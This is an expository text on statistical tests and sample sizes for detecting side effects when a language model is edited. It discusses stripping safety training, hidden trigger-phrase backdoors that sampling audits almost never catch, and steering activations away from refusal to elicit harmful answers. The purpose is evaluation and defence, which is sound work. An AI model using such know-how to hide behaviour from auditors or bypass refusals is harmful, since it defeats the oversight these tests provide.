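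Suppose the scores record only whether a reply is toxic. The bettor expects the edited model to be more toxic, so φ is 0.2 for a non-toxic reply and −0.2 for a toxic one, the most extreme values allowed in this example. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 40 percent when only the edited model's reply is toxic, falls by 40 percent when only the original's is, and otherwise stays the same. If 10 percent of the original model's replies and 30 percent of the edited model's are toxic, independently of each other, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 54 prompts.

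#### How the tolerance works

The test measures change as the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) over all permitted φ. In the example, this is 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.08. If the true difference is at most the tolerance ε, the wealth is multiplied on average by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The false-positive guarantee therefore applies to every change within the tolerance, not only to exact equality.

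A tolerance makes the test slower. The bettor in the example would need about 85 prompts with ε at 0.02 and about 590 with ε at 0.05. With ε at 0.06, the bettor's wealth would usually shrink, even though the true distance of 0.08 is greater than ε. The test can therefore miss changes slightly above the tolerance.

#### Results of the behavioural shift audit

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity. They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80 percent of trials, using up to 2,000 samples. It needed only hundreds of samples to detect versions that had changed more. The false-positive rate stayed below 5 percent.

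They then looked for side effects by fine-tuning the same Llama model on five groups of unrelated tasks. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and itself with different sampling settings. All five fine-tuned models differed from the original by more than this. The most toxic of the five had been fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less often.

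Basing the tolerance on a familiar change is sensible, because readers can understand "no more than a change of sampling settings" better than 0.0038. But the number can depend on the amount of training data. When Richter and colleagues gave the betting function more of it, the estimated distances for some models kept rising until the prompts ran out. An editor therefore needs to estimate the tolerance and run the test with similar amounts of data.

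The test also detects only changes that affect the grader's scores, and Richter and colleagues say it is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

### Whether exact equality is the right null hypothesis

Most of these tests can be used with a null hypothesis of exact equality. The case against it is simple:

1. Almost every edit changes the probabilities of some outputs, if only slightly.
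2. With enough samples, a good test will detect any difference, however small.
3. Whether the test rejects equality therefore depends mainly on how many samples the editor collects.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) makes the same point about statistical models in general, and adds that failing to reject equality isn't evidence that two distributions are equal. Someone who edits a model and tests for exact equality can therefore be alarmed by a trivial change or wrongly reassured about a serious one.

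The first premise is hard to dispute for edits that alter a model's weights, since log-probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. The second doesn't hold for every test, because the Hamming kernel can't detect some differences and a poor classifier may never improve. But evaluators still have to decide which differences matter, even if their test ignores some.

Some tests check whether a distribution has changed by more than a stated tolerance, rather than whether it has changed at all. Richter and colleagues' test is one example, and *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) builds a tolerance into a test that trains a classifier to tell two samples apart. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful changes. They test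 whether a measure of harm, such as the error rate, has risen significantly. This suits known harms, but it requires someone to decide in advance what counts as harm and to measure it.

Strict tests are easiest to defend when outside auditors use them. Cai and colleagues consider a customer who pays for one model and may secretly receive a cheaper one. Any substitution breaks the agreement, even if the customer can't tell the difference in quality. If the test had a tolerance, a dishonest company would also know how much it could change without being caught. Chauvin and colleagues add that even a small undisclosed change can prevent researchers from reproducing a result.

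Even auditors may need to tolerate some differences, because an honest company may use different hardware or numerical precision. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each service with two versions of the model, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagging the service only if it differed from both. This keeps the test strict and makes clear which differences are acceptable.

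An auditor wants to know whether the model is the one promised, but an editor already knows the model has changed and wants to know how much, so they need different null hypotheses. An editor can still use a strict test of equality to check the experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two independent samples from the same model before comparing different models. If a test on samples from the same model rejects equality much more often than its stated false-positive rate, something is wrong with the set-up.

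A test with a tolerance still can't show that a change is small, because it may fail to raise an alarm only because the sample is too small. To conclude that the change is small, the editor needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the change exceeds the tolerance.

### What a rejection leaves unknown

Finding that two output distributions differ doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for only 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences. For example, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B both solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems, but their outputs were very different because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

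A test that rejects equality doesn't show where the outputs changed. If an editor pools prompts from fifty languages, a rejection could reflect a slight change of tone in all of them or a collapse in one. A classifier's most confident guesses can offer clues, but they are more likely to reveal easily recognized differences, such as a new opening phrase, than subtle factual errors.

The result also applies only to the settings used in the test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on up to 75 percent harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. An editor who tested only with reasoning on would have missed most of the change, whatever test they used.

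### Large changes in small strata

A test on all the prompts together can miss severe damage in a small group of them. Kaplan saw the same problem across kinds of behaviour in a preliminary test of seven aspects of alignment, where the overall score did not change even though self-interest and the model's acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

The same thing happens across kinds of input. In the earlier example, an edit broke half the answers in a language that made up 0.02 percent of traffic. If nothing else changed, only one answer in 10,000 would reveal which model wrote it, and the best possible classifier would be right 50.005 percent of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, detecting the change with 80 percent power would take about 620 million held-out answers. If the test used only answers in that language, the best classifier would be right 75 percent of the time,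 and about 23 held-out answers would be enough.

Experiments on other kinds of data confirm the problem. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found that common methods for detecting changes in a data stream miss a change in a subgroup unless the subgroup is a large part of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that testing subgroups separately leads to far fewer missed changes.

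An editor should therefore run the test within each stratum, at a stricter significance level to limit false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to set that level, divides the usual 5 percent by the number of tests, so with fifty languages each test would need a p-value below 0.001. The work on unexpected side effects mentioned above sorts prompts into clusters by meaning and instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This usually detects more real changes when many groups have changed, but it allows a few false alarms.

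*Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) describes a betting-based test that chooses which data source to sample next. It usually picks the source where the difference has been largest so far, and occasionally picks one at random. If each language is a source, the test soon concentrates on one that appears damaged. This is efficient for establishing that at least one language has changed, but the others may receive very few prompts. An editor who wants to report on every language still needs to set a minimum number of prompts for each.

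## How many samples it takes to bound side effects

A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that an edit changed little. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had only a 5 percent chance of finding a significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. Its researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

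Researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on whether treatments were equivalent. In 67 percent of them, researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and found none for which researchers had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

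### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To avoid this mistake, the editor can use an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the change exceeds a chosen tolerance. The tolerance can't be zero because, as *Through the looking glass* explains, showing exact equality would take an infinite sample.

The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists. If Δ is the true change in accuracy and m is the tolerance, the two null hypotheses are

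Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m

If the editor can reject both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that Δ lies between −m and m. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for Δ fits between those limits. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail.

In the earlier example of 200 questions, the edited model lost 2 points of accuracy with a standard error of 1.4, so the 90 percent interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The editor can claim that accuracy changed by less than 5 points, but not by less than 4. With a tolerance of 2 points, the result is inconclusive because the data show neither a significant change nor a negligible one.

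A change can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether 12 models solved puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with a tolerance of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

A non-inferiority test checks only for change in the harmful direction. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power. A non-inferiority test suits a rate of dangerous answers, because a fall in that rate is not a concern. An equivalence test is better for detecting side effects in general, since an unexplained improvement is also a side effect. Gains and losses can cancel in either test, so the editor also needs a limit on how many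 individual answers may flip.

#### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Suppose the edit has no effect on average accuracy, but the two models differ in correctness on a share d of the questions. By Lakens's formula, the number of questions that gives an 80 percent chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

With Singh's median flip rate of 12 percent and a tolerance of 2 points, n is about 2,570. Singh's table gives 1,855 because it uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. A sample of 1,855 questions is right for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test can fail in two directions, so it would pass only about 60 percent of the time with that many questions.

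The number of questions needed depends on how often the original and edited models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. In Singh's data, compression typically flipped 14.0 percent of verdicts on MMLU and 4.8 percent on GPQA, a harder test, so MMLU needs nearly three times as many questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. A small real loss also raises it. If the edit lowers the score by 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points, the editor needs about 7,400 questions.

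Few published evaluations use enough samples to bound side effects. Among 309 comparisons involving newer compressed models, Singh could establish equivalence within 2 points in only 17.2 percent. Another 77.7 percent showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

#### Choosing the tolerance

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) says that no universal rule exists for choosing a tolerance, and asks researchers to state and justify theirs. In drug testing, by convention, the 90 percent interval for the ratio between the new drug and the reference drug must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

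When researchers have no better basis for choosing a tolerance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample could reliably detect. This is a poor rule for model edits, because an editor who tested fewer questions would get a looser tolerance. A tolerance based on consequences avoids this problem. For a model that receives a million requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of bad answers means 1,000 more bad answers a day, and the editor can decide whether that is acceptable before running the test.

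### The zero-failure bound

Some failures are so severe that the editor hopes to find none, such as gibberish in reply to an ordinary question. Suppose each output fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a confidence of 1 − α, the editor can rule out every p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

The smallest such p is 1 − α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound. To find how many clean outputs a given bound requires, we can solve for n instead:

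n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound at 95 percent confidence is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, but only for samples of more than 30.

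| Bound on the failure rate | Clean outputs needed at 95% confidence | Clean outputs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.003% | About 100,000 | About 154,000 |
| One in ten million | About 30 million | About 46 million |

Lowering the bound takes many more extra samples than raising the confidence level. Thirty million outputs is about 23 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study. The table's sample sizes are for independent outputs, so an editor who samples several turns from each conversation has to multiply them by the design effect.

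Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that testing on 100,000 WildChat conversations gave them a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of any behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 percent.

#### Mistakes with clean samples

Standard software can give misleading error bars when a sample contains no failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that ordinary bootstrap and Student intervals can then shrink to a single point at zero, which makes the estimate look certain. The bootstrap interval shrinks because resampling a sample with no failures can only produce more samples with no failures.

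Another mistake is to count cases in which the failure could not have occurred. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a checker on 209 defective cases and 62 sound ones, and it accepted none of the defective ones. An earlier version of the work divided by all 271 cases and reported an upper limit of 1.4 percent for wrongly accepting a defective case. The correct limit was 1.8 percent, because only the 209 defective cases could be wrongly accepted. The same mistake can cause a much larger error in a check for side effects. If 10,000 clean outputs include only 40 in Swahili, the failure rate in Swahili could still be as high as 7.2 percent.

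Repeated testing also weakens the bound. Suppose an edited model fails on 0.1 percent of inputs, which gives it a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires no failures on 2,995 inputs. If the editor responds to each failed test with a small repair that has no effect and then tests again on fresh inputs, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40 percent. If the editor reports only the last test, the evidence is much weaker than it appears.

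#### Using prior information

A Bayesian analysis combines the clean sample with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that real prior information is especially valuable when there are no failures, because priors meant to be neutral can disagree. A uniform prior gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.9/n.

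An editor could base a prior on earlier edits made with the same method. This assumes the new edit resembles the earlier ones, which may be what the editor is trying to find out. Reporting the zero-failure bound as well is safer, because readers can then see how much of the conclusion comes from the new data.

### When some failures appear

If x of the n outputs fail, the editor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit p_L and upper limit p_U solve

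Σ C(n, k) p_Lᵏ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from x to n

Σ C(n, k) p_Uᵏ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summing over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing x or more failures is only α/2, and at the upper limit, the chance of seeing x or fewer is α/2. The interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time when α is 0.05, whatever that rate is.

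For 3 failures in 100,000 outputs, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.0088 percent. The usual formula of 1.96 standard errors on each side would put the lower limit below zero.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) used this interval to bound the probability that a single prompt elicits a harmful answer. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, or roughly 10 to 100 short answers, they saw no harmful answers, so the lower limit was zero. The upper limits ranged from 3.8 to 28.4 percent. Even a much larger sample from one prompt would not bound the failure rate on any other prompt.

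If none of n samples fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n for a one-sided 95 percent bound and about 3.7/n for a two-sided 95 percent interval, so a report should state which it uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.00053 percent after a million evaluations with no failures, which matches a two-sided interval at 99 percent confidence. The rule of three, 3/n, gives 0.0003 percent.

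#### Allowing a few failures

An editor who requires a sample with no failures will often reject a good model. If the model's true failure rate is 0.05 percent, half the rate the editor wants to rule out, a sample of 2,995 outputs has a 78 percent chance of containing at least one failure. The editor can instead decide in advance to allow a few failures in a larger sample. The table shows plans that bound the failure rate at 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

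| Failures allowed | Outputs needed | True rate at which a model passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.0075% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 0.017% |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 0.030% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 0.048% |

The zero-failure plan requires the fewest samples, but a model will pass reliably only if its failure rate is about 13 times lower than the bound. The editor has to choose a plan before sampling, because switching from the zero-failure plan to the second plan after a failure gives a model whose failure rate exceeds the bound two chances to pass.

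### Comparing the failure rates of two models

A bound on the edited model's failure rate doesn't show what the edit did, since the original model may fail just as often. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ using separate samples from the two models, the editor needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

outputs from each model. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 percent level and the 0.84 from a power of 80 percent. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,750 outputs per model.

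Detecting a doubling in the failure rate takes far more outputs when failures are rare. An increase from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 outputs per model to detect, while an increase from 0.01 to 0.02 percent takes about 235,000.

Showing that an edit has not raised the failure rate by much calls for a non-inferiority test. If the original and edited models both fail 1 percent of the time, showing that any rise is below 0.5 percentage points takes about 4,900 outputs per model, at a one-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

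#### The saving from using the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce these sample sizes, because prompts on which the models agree add no noise to the difference in failure rates. Suppose only the original model fails on 0.2 percent of prompts, and only the edited model fails on 0.7 percent. The failure rate still rises by 0.5 points, but the models disagree on only 0.9 percent of prompts, so about 2,800 prompts are enough to detect the rise.

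The saving depends on the two models failing on the same prompts. If their failures are independent, the editor needs about 7,750 prompts again. On accuracy benchmarks, the overlap is usually large. Across Singh's comparisons, using the same questions for both models reduced the number needed by a factor of 4.2, and by factors of 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the changed verdicts. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model gets right and c the number that only the edited model gets right. If the edit did not change accuracy, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

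(b − c)² / (b + c)

With enough changed verdicts, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The editor can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly when there are only a few. In the example of 200 questions, b is 6 and c is 2. The chance of at least 6 heads in 8 tosses is 14 percent, so the loss is not significant.

Kübler and colleagues used the exact one-sided version of the test on a variant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that stored part of its attention calculations in 8 bits. The variant lost only 0.79 points of accuracy over 25,282 questions. But about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, and an imbalance that large would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 trials.

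They also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because these take compute without adding information. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the MMLU-Pro questions on which its verdict never changed. The remaining 6,807 of 12,032 questions included 86 percent of those that flipped under 4-bit compression. This filtering is efficient for detecting the small disturbances that compression usually causes, but it can miss side effects. The removed questions include those that the original model always answers correctly, and an edit that destroys knowledge the model reliably had would cause errors on those questions.

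### Many strata at once

Suppose the editor divides the inputs into 1,000 strata, such as fifty languages by twenty subjects, and wants to show that the failure rate in each is below 0.1 percent. If a stratum fails at exactly that rate, a sample of 2,995 outputs has a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. If all 1,000 strata failed at that rate, about 50 of the samples would contain no failures, and the editor would wrongly certify those strata.

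To be 95 percent confident in all the bounds together, the editor can use the Bonferroni correction and set α to 0.05/1,000 for each stratum. Each then needs

n = ln(0.00005) / ln(0.999) ≈ 9,900

clean outputs, or 9.9 million in all. The cost per stratum rises by a factor of only 3.3, because n depends on the logarithm of α. Most of the total comes from having 1,000 strata.

The correction is unnecessary if the editor plans to make only one claim, that every stratum's failure rate is below 0.1 percent, and to make it only if every output is clean. If any stratum had a failure rate of 0.1 percent or more, the chance that all 2,995 of its outputs were clean would be at most 5 percent, so the chance that every stratum was clean would also be at most 5 percent. This reduces the total to 3 million outputs, but the editor can't make the claim if there is a single failure in any stratum. To have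 an 80 percent chance of producing no failures, the model would need an average failure rate of about one in 13 million. With the correction, which requires 9,900 outputs per stratum, the editor can still report the bound for every clean stratum if others show failures.

#### What pooling assumes

The editor could instead pool the strata and bound only the average failure rate. If the strata are of equal size, 2,995 clean outputs drawn at random from all of them bound the average at 0.1 percent. Separate bounds require 3,300 times as many. But the average can be 0.1 percent even if one stratum always fails, as long as the other 999 never do. The sample would contain about three outputs from each stratum, and three clean outputs rule out only failure rates above 63 percent.

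Pooling therefore gives useful information about individual strata only if their failure rates are similar. A multilevel model makes a weaker version of this assumption by treating the rates as draws from a common distribution and pulling each estimate towards the average. Suppose that distribution has a mean of 0.1 percent and carries as much weight as 1,000 outputs, so it counts as 1 failure in 1,000. A language with 2 failures in 40 outputs has an observed rate of 5 percent, but the model's estimate is (1 + 2)/(1,000 + 40), or 0.29 percent. The lower estimate is reasonable if the failures were bad luck, but it hides the damage if the edit made the model worse in that language.

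Kübler and colleagues compare two tests for change, pooling and a max-drop test. The max-drop test finds the task with the most significant loss and uses simulation to check how often chance would produce one as significant. In simulations, pooling had more power than the max-drop test when an edit harmed every task, but less when it harmed only one. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, but the max-drop test gave 0.014. Since Kübler and colleagues tested many versions, this could still be a false alarm, but an editor should test the affected task again.

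### Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.003 percent of outputs, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the outputs without it. In 100,000 outputs there will be about 3 true cases and 100 false flags. *The First Positive* gives a medical example in which a condition affects one person in 250,000. If a test catches every case but also flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of its positive results are correct.

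The practical remedy is to have people read all the flagged outputs, of which there are only about 103 here. This removes the false flags but doesn't recover cases that the grader missed. If the readers reject every flag, the zero-failure bound still has to be divided by the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a language-model judge caught only about 20 percent of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If sensitivity for individual outputs were also 20 percent, bounding a rate at 0.1 percent would take about 15,000 clean outputs instead of 2,995.

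False flags also increase the number of outputs needed to compare models. Suppose an edit doubles the rate of a behaviour from 0.003 to 0.006 percent. With a perfect grader, the editor needs about 785,000 outputs per model to detect the increase. If the grader also flags 0.1 percent of the outputs that don't show the behaviour, from both models, and nobody checks the flags, the editor needs about 18 million per model.

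#### Correcting the rate

If people can't read every flag, the editor can correct the flagged rate using the grader's known error rates. Specificity is the share of innocent outputs that the grader leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, the sensitivity is s and the specificity is c, the expected flagged rate is

q = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ to get the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978:

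θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For example, if the grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent and flags 2 percent of outputs, the corrected rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 percent.

The estimator is unbiased when the error rates are known exactly, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states. But the editor has to estimate them from outputs that people have labelled, which is nearly impossible for rare behaviours. To correct a rate of 0.003 percent, the editor might want a standard error of 0.001 percentage points on the false-positive rate. If that false-positive rate is about 0.1 percent, people would have to label about 10 million outputs without the behaviour.

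The formula can also fail. If the grader flags fewer outputs than its estimated false-positive rate predicts, the corrected rate is negative, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets it to zero. That zero doesn't mean the behaviour is absent. If s + c is close to 1, the grader is hardly better than guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* adds that no correction can help when a grader flags nothing, because there is no signal to reweight.

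As with prediction-powered inference, each model needs its own correction, which can remove an apparent effect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions when scored automatically. Separate corrections reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Poor graders are especially dangerous in equivalence tests, which are meant to show that any change is small. A grader that misses most of a change makes an equivalence test easier to pass, although it would make a test for the existence of a change harder to pass. A grader that never flags anything makes every edit look harmless. An editor can check for this problem by running the whole test on a deliberately damaged model and making sure that the model fails.

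### Limits that more samples cannot remove

One limit comes from the number of possible outputs. Suppose the original model answers a prompt by choosing uniformly from k possible answers, and the edited model chooses uniformly from a random half of them. This is a large change, with a total variation distance of 0.5. But an editor who doesn't know which half was chosen can detect the change only because answers repeat more often, and repeats are rare until the number of samples approaches √k. For Llama-3's roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token answers, the editor would need about 10¹²⁷ samples.

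Theorists who study this problem have found the number of samples needed in the worst case to detect any two distributions on k outcomes that differ by a total variation distance of ε. Up to a constant factor, it is the larger of

k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √k / ε²

If the editor groups the answers into 1,000 meanings and wants to detect a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 3,200 samples, which is feasible. But no test can guarantee to detect every change in free text from a realistic number of samples, so practical tests look only for certain kinds of change or use token probabilities as well as sampled text.

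Sampling also can't bound behaviour on inputs outside the set being sampled. Suppose two edited models behave identically on every request in a log and differently on everything else. Any sample from the log is equally likely under both models, so no analysis of it can distinguish them. If a log omits 30 percent of requests and the editor bounds the failure rate inside it at 0.1 percent, the failure rate across all requests could still be as high as 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 100, or about 30 percent. Any tighter bound requires assuming that the omitted requests resemble the logged ones. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases and puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

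An input can also be in the sampling frame but too rare to be likely to show up in a sample. Suppose an edit leaves a model with a hidden trigger phrase that makes it give dangerous answers, and the phrase appears in one request in 10¹⁵. A sample of 30 million requests has at most a 3 in 100 million chance of containing it. The editor will almost certainly see no dangerous answers and can correctly report that fewer than one in ten million ordinary requests gets one. But that bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and someone who knows the phrase can send it whenever they like.

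## Estimating side effects too rare to sample directly

A behaviour can be rare for two reasons. Suppose an edited model gives one dangerous answer per ten million requests. It might give one every time it receives a certain kind of input, which makes up one request in ten million, and never otherwise. Or it might have a one-in-ten-million chance of giving one on any request. An editor who draws a new request for each output will almost certainly see no failures in either case, so a zero-failure bound can't distinguish them.

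Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate them by using the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed input produces the behaviour when the model is sampled once. If the model gives output y to input x with probability P(y|x), and B(y) is 1 when y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the elicitation probability is

p(x) = Σ P(y|x) B(y)

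The overall rate is the average of p(x) over the target population. In the first case, p(x) is 1 for a few inputs and 0 for the rest, and in the second it is 0.0000001 for every input.

In the first case, only a few inputs trigger the behaviour, and the editor has to find them or infer that they exist. Studying ordinary prompts more closely won't help. In the second case, the editor can use any prompt, but its rarest outputs are hard to observe.

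Real models fall between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0 percent of the questions received at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6 and 63.9 percent, so the difference between the two models was not visible from a single answer per question.

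The automatic judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of questions would get at least one false flag.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare outputs common and then corrects for having done so. The editor draws k outputs from a proposal model, which shows the behaviour more often than the edited model does. If p(y) is the probability of output y under the edited model and q(y) its probability under the proposal, the estimated elicitation probability is

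(1/k) Σ B(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the output's weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the edited model can. Survey statisticians use the same weighting to correct for unequal sampling, but here it applies to outputs instead of prompts.

Suppose the edited model can give two harmful answers to a prompt, A and B, with a total probability of 0.0001. The table compares two proposals.

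| Harmful answer | Edited model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 9 |
| B | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 outputs are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 0.0001. Its standard error is 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. Direct sampling would need about a million outputs for the same precision.

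With the poor proposal, half the outputs are also harmful, but nearly all of them are B. In 999 tests out of 1,000, A never appears and the estimate is about 0.00001, which is ten times too low. In the remaining test, A appears once and the estimate is about 0.09, which is 900 times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over many tests, but an editor runs only one test.

The usual checks don't catch this. The standard error calculated from a typical sample is again a tenth of the estimate. Another common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each harmful output. It falls when a few outputs dominate the estimate, but here it is about 50 for both proposals, because all the weights the editor sees are equal.

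Mixing the edited model into the proposal limits how far one answer can distort the estimate. If a tenth of the answers come from the edited model, no weight can exceed 10. However, this doesn't make the missing answer likely to appear.

#### Steered proposals

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering the model, partly removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing harmful requests. They can also mix in the original model's next-token probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the combination of settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

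This approach matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. However, the reference values for the rarest events are rough, because they came from 10,000 direct samples per question, which would contain about one harmful answer at a probability of 0.0001. The comparison also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful answers.

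Angell and colleagues also reworded 309 of the questions 25 times each and found that the elicitation probability could change by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion, but 0.15 percent of the time for the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the high estimates but can't check one as low as five in a trillion. That estimate could be far too low if the proposal missed the most likely harmful answers. Either way, someone editing a model who studies only one wording of a request learns little about the others.

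#### Proposals made by changing the weights

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, which the editor may not have. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a signal that can be calculated before the event has ever occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size.

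They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, with reference probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. When they estimated the probabilities of events rarer than 10⁻⁷ from only 128 GPT-2 outputs, 95 percent of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across the events.

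Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare answers without training a proposal. They start from one answer, repeatedly cut it at a random point and regenerate the rest, accepting or rejecting each change so that answers with unusual scores become more common. They then combine samples taken with different strengths of bias. The method makes small local changes to a text, so it can fail to reach a very different kind of answer. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it never produced any of them.

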